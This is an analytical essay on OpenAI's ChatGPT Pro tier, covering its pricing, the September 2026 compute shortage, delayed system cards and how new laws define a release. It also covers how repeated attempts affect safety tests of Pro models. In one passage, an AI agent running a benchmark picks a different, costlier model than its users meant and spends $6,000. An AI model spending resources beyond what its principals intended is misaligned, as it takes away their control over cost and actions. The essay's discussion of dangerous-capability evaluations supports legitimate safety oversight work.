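In January 2025, a month after the launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it "much more than we expected". *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he also said he had chosen the price himself and had thought it would make money. He was also considering charging by usage. OpenAI had priced Plus just as informally, after testing $20 and $42 and finding that people thought $42 "a little too much".

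Pro lost money despite appearing to be a profitable luxury. Altman had expected a profit, so the loss does not show that OpenAI had no interest in one. OpenAI also did not base the price of Pro or Plus on a careful estimate of cost. For Plus, it asked what people were willing to pay, which is how a seller sets prices when versioning.

Even an unprofitable plan can bring in useful revenue. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Pro generates at least $25 million per month for OpenAI* relayed an estimate from the news site The Information, which called it conservative. That is $300 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the $12 billion OpenAI hoped to earn in 2025. The Information later reported that, at the start of 2026, OpenAI expected Pro to remain a very small part of its subscriber base. Such a small group can still matter financially, because one $200 subscriber brings in as much as 25 subscribers on the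 $8 Go plan.

By mid-2026 OpenAI had set limits on most of the work Pro subscribers could give its agents, but the limits were very generous. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, ran long coding and other agent tasks on several subscriptions until it exhausted the weekly limits. According to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*, it found that full use of the $200 plan would cost up to $14,000 at OpenAI's developer prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI starts to lose money on that plan when a subscriber uses more than 5.7 per cent of the allowance, and on Plus and the $100 Pro plan when a subscriber uses more than 11.4 per cent.

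The $14,000 is what a subscriber's maximum use would cost at developer prices, not what it would cost OpenAI. At the break-even point of 5.7 per cent, a subscriber uses about $800 worth at those prices, and the $200 fee just covers OpenAI's cost. SemiAnalysis must therefore have put that cost at about a quarter of what developers pay, or about $3,500 for a subscriber who used everything. Because the firm measured how much people could use rather than how much they did, its estimate does not show whether Pro was profitable in 2026.

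OpenAI changed how it priced heavy use. Pro subscribers had paid the same per deep research report as Plus subscribers later would. In 2026 the $200 plan offered 20 times the usage of Plus for 10 times the price, so each unit of usage cost half as much. OpenAI would not have given its heaviest users this discount if it were only rationing scarce processors.

Competition is a likely reason for the discount. Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, also sold a $200 plan, and SemiAnalysis valued full use of Anthropic's plan at about $8,000. TechSpot noted that subscriptions have been central to both companies' growth, which makes it risky for either to tighten its limits. OpenAI may accept losses on its heaviest users to keep them from leaving, and early access to new products gives them another reason to stay. Keeping these users is also a commercial motive, but it differs from both rationing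 and charging eager customers as much as they will pay.

### The shortage of September 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, strained OpenAI's pricing. The model can operate a computer much as a person does, and it used up subscribers' allowances faster than its predecessor did. On 9 September, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product for ChatGPT and Codex, called demand "unprecedented" and warned that OpenAI might have to pause Pro sales. The next day, OpenAI closed the $200 plan to new subscribers and to people upgrading from cheaper plans.

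Sottiaux said OpenAI paused sign-ups for the $200 plan because it put the most strain on the company's systems. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted "the smallest step" that would preserve "the broadest access possible". Existing subscribers kept the plan. The $100 Pro plan, Plus, Go, company accounts and the developer API stayed on sale, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*.

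OpenAI does not seem to have staged the shortage to make the model look desirable. Sottiaux had told users not to worry because the company had enough computing capacity. When one of them quoted this back to him, he admitted that he should not have underestimated Astra, according to 鲍's report *需求过大，OpenAI宣布暂停200美元Pro 20X新增订阅，已订用户不受影响* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The best evidence for rationing is that OpenAI turned away customers who wanted to pay $200 while still accepting those who paid $20. But a company that cared only about revenue might have done the same. If subscribers used their whole allowances, one person on the $200 plan would take up as much capacity as 20 on Plus, who together pay $400. With fixed capacity, the company would then earn more by stopping sales of the $200 plan and selling Plus instead.

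Adding processors may not end computing shortages for long. OpenAI stopped selling Plus in November 2023 because it ran short of computing capacity when use surged after its first developer conference. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, but it still ran short in 2026.

According to the Wallstreetcn report, agents' total demand for computing is roughly the number of agents times the tasks each one does times the computing each task needs. A better model raises all three, since people run more agents and trust them with longer jobs. The number of agents could grow by 20 per cent while total demand grew by 300 per cent, so a limit on the number of subscribers would hold back only a small part of the growth.

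### The $500 plan and what followed

OpenAI resumed sales of the $200 plan on 29 September after a 19-day pause, but gave new subscribers a smaller allowance. It planned to move existing subscribers to the same allowance on 30 October, which would halve what they could do with ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026). The price would stay at $200, while the new $500 plan offered the largest allowance.

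OpenAI wrote in *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* that the lower allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models". That explanation makes sense if a newer model uses less of the allowance for the same job, as may have been true of GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model OpenAI released that day. It is less convincing for people who mainly used Astra, because half the allowance let them do only about half as much work.

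On 29 October, the day before the cut would have reached existing subscribers, OpenAI cancelled it, raised newer $200 subscribers to the old limit, and doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. It had stopped selling the $200 plan for lack of capacity only seven weeks earlier. OpenAI gave no reason for the reversal in its release notes. It may have found more computing capacity, made its models cheaper to run, or feared losing customers.

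Some of what OpenAI reserved for more expensive plans that autumn looks more like versioning. The clearest example is Astra Ultrafast, the faster service limited to the $500 plan, because delay is one of the things Shapiro and Varian say sellers can vary between versions. If computing cost were the only concern, OpenAI could have sold the service to other Pro subscribers for credits that covered the full cost of each fast answer. OpenAI may also have wanted to limit how many people could use the service at once, so the restriction doesn't prove versioning, but it does give people who care about speed a reason to pay $500.

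A shortage of processors does not easily explain why OpenAI kept two features from Plus subscribers. Space, a shared place to keep documents and files, went to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers in September but not to Plus. Storing and sharing documents takes little computing compared with running an agent, although Space also lets people ask ChatGPT to revise them. Only Pro subscribers got a test feature that suggests the next message to send to Codex, and OpenAI did not count the suggestions against their usage limits.

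Dots are a more mixed case. OpenAI launched them on Pro just 19 days after it stopped selling the $200 plan, and each dot runs on Astra, the model that had caused the shortage, so starting with a small group makes sense as rationing. But for the first month OpenAI did not count dots towards Pro subscribers' allowances, so using them cost nothing extra. That is more typical of an introductory offer than of a company rationing computing power.

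The evidence for rationing is strongest for GPT-4.5 and the September pause, while the evidence for versioning is strongest for Ultrafast and Space. Deep research and dots fit both explanations. High computing cost explains why OpenAI charges a lot for the pro settings or limits their use, but not why Plus subscribers cannot buy even a few answers a month.

### Whether a cost limit can also serve safety

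A defender of Pro-first release can accept most of this and reply that OpenAI's motive does not matter. A small first group limits the harm from unknown faults whether OpenAI kept it small out of caution or because it lacked processors. Caps on use also limit harm, whatever the motive. With a cap of 100 deep research reports a month per Pro account, somebody who wanted 10,000 in a month, perhaps to mass-produce propaganda, would have needed 100 accounts, which would have cost $20,000.

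The reply holds for harms that grow with use, such as an agent's mistakes, prompt injection and bulk misuse. It is much weaker where a single answer could do great damage. A person looking for help with a weapon might need only one good report, and in February 2025 getting one cost at most $200.

A cost limit and a safety limit also restrict different things. Constantin contrasts the September pause with one in August, when OpenAI held back Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. The August concern was what people could do with the model at all. In September OpenAI needed to reduce the load on its systems, and people turned away from the $200 plan could still use Astra on a cheaper one.

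The greater difficulty is that OpenAI can lift a cost limit as soon as it has enough processors or a cheaper model, even if it has not yet fixed a fault that the small group of users exposed. At the rate *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found for the cheapest models, a price high enough to discourage casual misuse would halve in about 13 months, while the possible harm stayed the same. Under commercial pressure, OpenAI can lift a limit even sooner. When it doubled the agent allowances on its $100 and $500 plans in October 2026, it mentioned no safety test that the increase had to pass.

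## The objection that a paid tier is already a public release

Caution and a shortage of processors can both justify starting with a small group of users, but neither is an obvious reason to tell the public less about a product in the meantime. In February 2025, OpenAI sold access to deep research for 23 days before it published the system card. Critics mostly accepted the small launch but objected that OpenAI had not counted it as a release when deciding what to disclose.

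### Twenty-three days without a system card

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model that free users could also try, and published the *o3-mini System Card*. According to the card, o3-mini was the first model to reach medium risk for autonomy, a category that includes the ability to do AI research.

Two days later, Pro subscribers received deep research, which ran on an early version of the full o3. The announcement contained no risk rating or safety test results.

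On 3 February, OpenAI added a note to the announcement. It wrote that it had tested the model, completed its governance reviews and rated the model medium risk. It had also tested the particular risks of web browsing and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to share the details "in a system card when we widen access to Plus users". On 5 February it extended deep research to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, still without publishing the card.

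OpenAI published the card and gave Plus subscribers access on 25 February. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews AI tools on his blog, noted that day that Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month and Pro subscribers got 120.

OpenAI had handled Operator differently. Ten days before it launched deep research, it released Operator to Pro subscribers only and published the system card the same day. So the company was able to prepare a card in time for a Pro-only launch.

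### Brundage's and Mowshowitz's objections

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was excited to try deep research but regretted that it came without a system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". OpenAI had promised "even more rigorous testing" in the following weeks. Brundage found this too vague, since it could mean that OpenAI had run automated tests but no red teaming yet, or that it would stop the deployment if later testing produced a high risk rating. He agreed that iterative deployment was valuable, but wrote that it did not mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

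OpenAI partly answered his questions. Its note of 3 February confirmed that it had completed the evaluations its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) later listed external red teaming among the work done "prior to releasing deep research", but did not make clear whether that meant before the Pro launch or the Plus launch. Because the framework limited releases to medium risk, a later high rating should have forced OpenAI to withdraw the product or strengthen its safeguards. But in the launch post, OpenAI made only the Plus release conditional on further checks.

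Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked OpenAI for an explanation and received the same statement it published on 3 February. He also reported that OpenAI ran its safety tests before even a limited release, but thought it had to share the findings only once a new model reached Plus users, free users or API developers. OpenAI's public statement covered only deep research, so the evidence that this was a general rule comes from Mowshowitz's report.

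Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should have treated release to the paid tier as a public release. "Anyone can now pay the $200," he wrote, and people in countries where OpenAI did not yet offer the product could perhaps reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Somebody who ran out of queries could open another account. The subscription therefore did little to keep out a determined person with bad intentions. He did see an important difference between a chatbot and an API, which lets developers send requests automatically and build a model into other products. Both are much harder through a chat window with a monthly cap.

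Mowshowitz also worried about the precedent. He suspected, without confirmation, that OpenAI had rushed the launch because of R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. He thought deep research was probably safe. But if OpenAI postponed disclosure under this much competitive pressure, he doubted it would do better with a more dangerous model and stronger competition.

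The timing made the o3-mini card less useful too. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not seem to have used deep research when testing o3-mini, and argued that it should for future models. An outsider who read the o3-mini card on 1 February would have learned about a weaker model than the one OpenAI started selling the next day.

### OpenAI's case for waiting

OpenAI tested the model before giving it to Pro subscribers, though the public lacked the evidence behind its risk rating for 23 days. According to the system card, OpenAI ran evaluations throughout the model's development, with a final round before launch. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided the risk level in each category.

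The slow reports and the monthly cap also reduced some risks, and Mowshowitz was somewhat sympathetic to the view that such a product was mostly harmless. OpenAI also kept its promise, since Plus subscribers did not get access before the card came out.

Waiting may have produced a better card. OpenAI used part of the interval for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks", which a card from 2 February could not have included. But the company could have published what it had and updated it later. Outside experts could then have pointed out gaps while the product still had relatively few users, when iterative deployment is supposed to make corrections easiest.

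OpenAI's own rules make its position harder to defend. It applied the medium-risk limit, which governs what it may deploy, before it gave Pro subscribers deep research, and it described the Pro release in the card as "launching deep research". OpenAI therefore treated the release as a deployment when it decided what to test, but not when it decided what to publish.

One possible reason for using two standards is that a dangerous model can cause harm as soon as one person has it, so testing must come before any release, whereas publishing the system card might matter more as the product reaches more people. This reasoning suits some purposes of a system card, such as informing public debate. It suits others less well. A subscriber who wants to know whether hidden instructions on a website could expose confidential information needs the answer however many others use the product. A biosecurity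 expert who doubts the medium rating needs the card in time to challenge it before a malicious user can subscribe.

Both critics argued that outsiders should be able to check a company's safety judgement when it starts selling a product, and that a promise to publish later doesn't allow this. Neither claimed that the missing card had caused harm.

### How the rules define a release

In February 2025, OpenAI's disclosure obligations for deep research came mainly from voluntary commitments. Legislators have since written several definitions of release into law. The table compares how these rules apply to a new, highly capable model that OpenAI offers only to Pro subscribers.

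| Rule | Applies since | Does a Pro-only release count? | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (voluntary) | July 2023 | Probably, but "public release" has no definition | A public safety report, with no deadline |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | 21 May 2024 | The disclosure promise does not depend on a release | Public information on how the company carries out its commitments |
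| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Yes, if it includes customers in the EU | A public summary of training data, and technical documents for regulators on request |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 August 2025, with the Act's duties | Yes, on the same condition | A safety report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | A public report by the day of release |
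| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes, once the law takes effect | A public report by the day of release |

### The White House and Seoul commitments

OpenAI and six other companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, promising to publish reports on safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits that scope to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

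Deep research probably fell within that scope. It more than doubled o3-mini's best score on Humanity's Last Exam, though it used tools to do so. It also gave the public its first access to the full o3, even if OpenAI had arguably released a product and not a new model.

Whether the release was "public" is less certain, because the commitments do not define the word. The word fits in its ordinary sense, since a newspaper is public even if its readers pay for it. OpenAI did not choose the subscribers or ask what they wanted the product for. But the company called this a "limited release", and the commitments allow for a stage between private testing and a full launch.

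Even if the Pro launch was a public release, OpenAI may not have broken the promise as written, because the commitments set no deadline for the report. However, the stated reason for publishing was that users should understand the limitations of "the AI systems they use or interact with", and Pro subscribers were users from the first day. Mowshowitz claimed only that OpenAI had acted against the spirit of the commitments, and the text supports that claim better than it would support a claim of clear breach.

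Mowshowitz also cited the Seoul commitments, which companies made on 21 May 2024 and the UK government recorded in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These help his case less. The phrase he quoted about "public releases" comes from the White House document. At Seoul, companies promised public transparency about how they carried out their commitments, but not a report for every model. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* shows that they also made an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details.

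The companies also agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025. OpenAI already had a public framework and rated deep research before its Pro launch, so the Seoul text barely supports a complaint about the card's date.

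### California and New York

California's law is much clearer. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines "deploy" as making a model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying ...". The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for expensive plans, so offering a model to a single paying customer counts as deploying it.

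Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For a company of OpenAI's size, the report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is sufficient. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026 and notes that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

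The law exempts access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model. This clearly covers red teamers. It does not cover Pro subscribers, because they paid OpenAI $200 a month to get their own work done, and OpenAI advertised deep research for serious work in finance, science and engineering. OpenAI might argue that their use was also a last stage of testing, as the safety case for Pro-first release holds, but learning from paying customers does not make evaluation the primary purpose of their access.

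If SB 53 had been in force in February 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to publish a report on 2 February. That depends on whether the early o3 qualified as a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published the total for o3.

The mandatory report could also have been much shorter than the card OpenAI eventually published. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The required summaries would therefore have covered risks such as help with biological weapons, but not the card's tests for bias or its work on protecting personal information. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, although they must explain the redactions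 in general terms.

New York will apply almost the same rule from 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines "deploy" in exactly the same words as California's law, and the Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) sets the same deadline.

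EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers under the law and that its attorney general had announced a unit dedicated to enforcing it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

### The European Union

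The EU AI Act defines placing a model "on the market" as "the first making available" of the model in the EU. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model built into a chatbot that people can reach through a website. A Pro-only launch in Europe fits this description. Because the definition covers only the first supply, a later release to Plus does not change the date on which the model was placed on the market.

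The Commission goes further than OpenAI's critics did. Under its guidelines, a model also counts as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others, so a company could have legal duties for a model that no customer has used directly. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, but the EU's courts have the final say.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. OpenAI first offered deep research to European Pro subscribers in February 2025, so releasing it without a system card did not break the Act.

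The Act would not have required OpenAI to publish such a card either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, while much of the other information goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that can create "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. This can happen before training is complete.

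OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which describes how developers can meet their obligations. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. For models with systemic risk, signatories prepare a safety report before placing the model on the market and submit it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European regulators could therefore receive a detailed safety report on a Pro-only model while its subscribers received none.

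The Act also does not cover a launch that excludes Europe, as Operator's did, unless the model itself is already on the market there. OpenAI could in principle release a new model to Americans first and postpone its European duties, although California's law would now require a public report on the day of release.

### New products built on models already released

The laws in California and New York require public reports on models, and OpenAI now often uses Pro-first release for products that run on a model it has already released. For example, OpenAI released dots almost four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, the model they run on. A report on Astra would satisfy California's rule for both, unless OpenAI had substantially modified the model for dots. The EU AI Act's rules for models work similarly, since Astra needs to enter the market only once, but the Act has separate rules for AI systems.

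California also largely lets developers decide what counts as a substantial modification. SB 53 requires each large company to describe in its safety framework how it determines when a modified model needs a new report. A company could decide that giving a model a permanent computer, access to a user's accounts and permission to make purchases changes the product but not the model. It could then sell the agent to Pro subscribers without publishing a new report, even though the added abilities create risks that the original report may not cover.

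## Safety testing of the models sold only to Pro subscribers

The pro settings, like dots, run on models that OpenAI also releases in ordinary form, but they use far more computing power on each question. OpenAI has mostly tested the base model, the ordinary version on which a pro setting runs, and assumed that the results hold for both. The clearest exceptions are GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, for which it reran some tests of dangerous capabilities. If Pro worked mainly as a safety stage, one would expect OpenAI to test the pro settings most closely, because they are usually the most capable systems it sells.

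| Pro setting | Launch | Safety documentation | Tests that OpenAI reported rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 pro mode | December 2024 | Launch post with capability results only | None in the launch post |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Reference to the o3 card | None |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Included in the GPT-5 card | Biology |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | No card of its own | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No card of its own; the GPT-5.4 card covers the Thinking version | None |
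| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Included in the GPT-5.5 card | Some biology and one cybersecurity test |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | Not mentioned in the summary that opens the Astra card | None in that summary or the launch post |

### How repeated attempts raise a model's abilities

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 20 per cent of attempts. If it makes *n* independent attempts, each with a probability *p* of success, and something always picks out a correct answer when there is one, the chance of success is

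1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. The extra attempts raise the chance of a correct answer without adding to the model's knowledge.

Irregular, a security firm, had GPT-5.5 attempt eleven long simulated cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts on average, but it completed seven of the eleven attacks at least once.

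The formula usually overstates the gain, because questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half will score 50 per cent however often it tries. The next table compares the formula with two real sets of results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on expert-level cybersecurity tasks and reported the results in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

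| Test and model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK expert tasks, GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% (five) | 97.6% |
| UK expert tasks, GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% (five) | 99.6% |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% (four) | 96.2% |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% (four) | 99.98% |

Extra attempts added between 11 and 24 percentage points. The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still more than 25 points below the prediction. The UK figures have margins of error of up to 20 points, so those gains are approximate.

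These tests also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, whereas a pro setting has to choose one answer to show. If it chose correctly half the time when a right answer was available, the 83 per cent in the example would fall to 42 per cent. Choosing the most common answer can even do worse than a single attempt. If 20 per cent of attempts are right but 40 per cent make the same mistake, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and more attempts will make that more likely.

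Choosing among several answers is easiest when someone can check them quickly. An attacker can test hacking code by running it, but testing advice on growing a virus requires laboratory work. Repeated attempts should therefore help more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, other things being equal.

### The reliability test for o1 pro mode

OpenAI promoted o1 pro mode with the four-out-of-four test described earlier, which it called "4/4 reliability". For competitive programming, where contestants may submit several solutions, OpenAI generated four samples for each submission and counted only the worst.

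The tests in the table above, by contrast, give credit for a single success. A model that answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time would pass the 4/4 test on it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If a pro setting could make eight attempts and always pick a correct one when there was one, its success rate would rise to 83 per cent, and it would pass the 4/4 test about 48 per cent of the time. Extra computing can therefore make a model's occasional ability dependable for users.

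Reliability matters for safety as well as for customers, because dangerous projects usually have many steps. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI notes that errors in biology projects compound and that one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. Somebody who gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten about 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the figure is about 60 per cent.

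In the launch post, OpenAI cited outside experts who found pro mode more accurate and comprehensive, especially in data science, programming and case law. The post included no results on how pro mode handled dangerous requests.

### From o3-pro to GPT-5

OpenAI was more explicit when it released o3-pro in June 2025, writing that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referring readers to the o3 system card for safety details.

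Miles Brundage, who had criticised the missing deep research card four months earlier, objected again, arguing that a system card should cover the whole system because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would barely change, he thought it should say so. The o3 card contained many test scores, and Zvi Mowshowitz simply asked to see o3-pro's scores, which were presumably different, on the same charts.

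In August 2025 OpenAI gave the kind of explanation Brundage had asked for. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the Pro version as the ordinary thinking model with "parallel test time compute", meaning it works on several attempts at once. OpenAI judged that the ordinary model's safety results were "strong proxies" for the Pro version's, so it did not repeat the tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it, invents facts or deceives users.

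OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran its biological tests on the Pro version too, because extra attempts could raise some scores. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the high threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definite evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but thought it was close. As a precaution, it had decided to apply the stronger safeguards to both versions.

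OpenAI put the Pro scores in charts and in its commentary compared the models as a group with human experts:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, all models beat the median expert score of 22.1 per cent.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, all models scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. ChatGPT agent did best.
- On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, all models beat 63 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. None beat 80 per cent, the score the experts would have achieved by pooling their answers. The older o3 did best.
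- On a new set of questions about unpublished protocols, the ordinary GPT-5 thinking model did best, one point ahead of o3.

OpenAI named another model as the top scorer on three of these tests, which suggests that the Pro version did not lead on any of them. This supports the proxy assumption, at least for GPT-5 and for biology.

Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's priorities. He argued that, unless a test involved time pressure, the company should run its dangerous-capability tests on the Pro version and could skip the others. The outside testers whose findings OpenAI summarised, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the security firm Pattern Labs, also reported on the ordinary thinking model rather than Pro, so the results for Pro came from OpenAI alone.

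### Do tests of the base model carry over?

The argument for relying on base-model tests is that a determined user can imitate a pro setting. Anyone with access to a model through OpenAI's API can ask it the same question many times and have a model pick the best reply. This would capture much of the benefit of a pro setting, though not all of it, because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning. A base model is therefore safe to release only if it is safe under repeated use, and if it is, a pro setting should add little danger.

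This works only if OpenAI allows for repeated attempts when it tests the base model, as it often does in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran each hacking puzzle 16 times and scored the model on whether it could succeed within 12 attempts. It counted a simulated network attack as a success if any of 16 trials worked. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI went further and let the model search real software for weaknesses in campaigns that lasted several days, with many lines of investigation running in parallel. That probably demanded more of the model than any single question from a Pro subscriber would. The model found promising flaws but did not build a complete working attack.

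Other tests measure single attempts. OpenAI scores CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, by average success on one attempt, because an attacker who needs fewer tries is harder to detect. A pro setting could do noticeably better on such a test. The UK institute found that GPT-5.5's performance was still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, so a score can depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow.

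A Pro model's refusals are harder to predict than its abilities. In one GPT-5 test, OpenAI used known tricks to request help with non-violent crimes, and the thinking model responded safely 99.5 per cent of the time. If its failures were random, a set of eight answers would include at least one unsafe answer about 4 per cent of the time. A pro setting that selected the fullest of the eight might pick the unsafe one over seven refusals. One that selected the most common answer would almost always discard the unsafe one and be safer than the base model. Only a test of the Pro version would show which effect is larger.

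In GPT-5's cyber tests, the small version of the thinking model completed one simulated attack without hints in two of 30 trials, while the full-sized version completed it in none. This shows that a version's general ability does not reliably predict how it will do on a particular dangerous task. The small version is a separate model, so the result is not direct evidence about Pro.

Tests of the base model may also become a weaker proxy for the pro version as pro settings change. A setting that makes several attempts at the same question is fairly close to what OpenAI tests in the base model. But GPT-6 Pro assigns different parts of a question to several agents, so it could behave in ways that one agent working alone would not.

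### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only Thinking. Later that month, two independent researchers wrote that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and computer use. They also wrote that they could find no public safety tests of it.

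They based the claim about Pro's abilities on the general benchmark scores that OpenAI had published for it. They used those scores to predict how Pro would perform on biology and mathematics tests for which it had no public results, and were less sure about coding.

The researchers had discovered the gap by accident. During a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, they meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions testing biology research skills. Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the test for them, selected GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000. Pro scored 78.3 per cent on the part about interpreting scientific figures, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with extra tools. When the researchers looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare with their own, they found none for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's system card for that generation compared the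 Instant and Thinking versions on its standard tests of harmful content.

The researchers guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for biology with both helpful and harmful uses for at least two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The LAB-Bench result is weak evidence for this, because reading figures well is a general scientific skill and very different from being able to help somebody make a weapon.

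They thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro would cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI runs its models on its own servers behind filters that block dangerous requests. They objected that releasing the strongest version without published tests set a bad precedent and gave other researchers a false picture of what the best models could do. They accepted that OpenAI might have tested Pro privately, but said they would bet "significant money" that any such tests were less thorough than those for Thinking.

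Readers soon corrected parts of the argument. The researchers had written that nobody seemed to have noticed the problem before, but a reader pointed them to OpenAI's statement about o3-pro, and they then learned of the "strong proxies" passage in the GPT-5 card and the earlier objections from Brundage and Mowshowitz. They added a correction saying that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with repeated attempts added. They also conceded that "best system" would have been more accurate than "best model".

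The correction weakens the claim that OpenAI had released an untested model. It does not address the critics' other point, that OpenAI had thought Pro worth testing separately when GPT-5 came close to a biological threshold, but outsiders could not tell whether it had considered doing so again for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. A partial answer is that OpenAI already rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as high in both biology and cybersecurity and applied the matching safeguards, so a better score from Pro would have changed the rating only if it had reached the critical threshold.

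The researchers proposed that a team of one to three people should test important models soon after release, and named cost as the main obstacle. One reader suggested a cheaper experiment: query GPT-5.4 Thinking repeatedly, let a model choose the best answer, and compare it with the answer from a single attempt. Another reader thought companies would publish such tests only if the law required it. But even California's SB 53 may not require a new report for a pro setting, since OpenAI could argue that the setting, like an agent built on an existing model, doesn't need one.

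### What OpenAI found when it tested GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after it released GPT-5.4 Pro. It again used the base model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro, but only "generally", and it tested Pro separately where it judged the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

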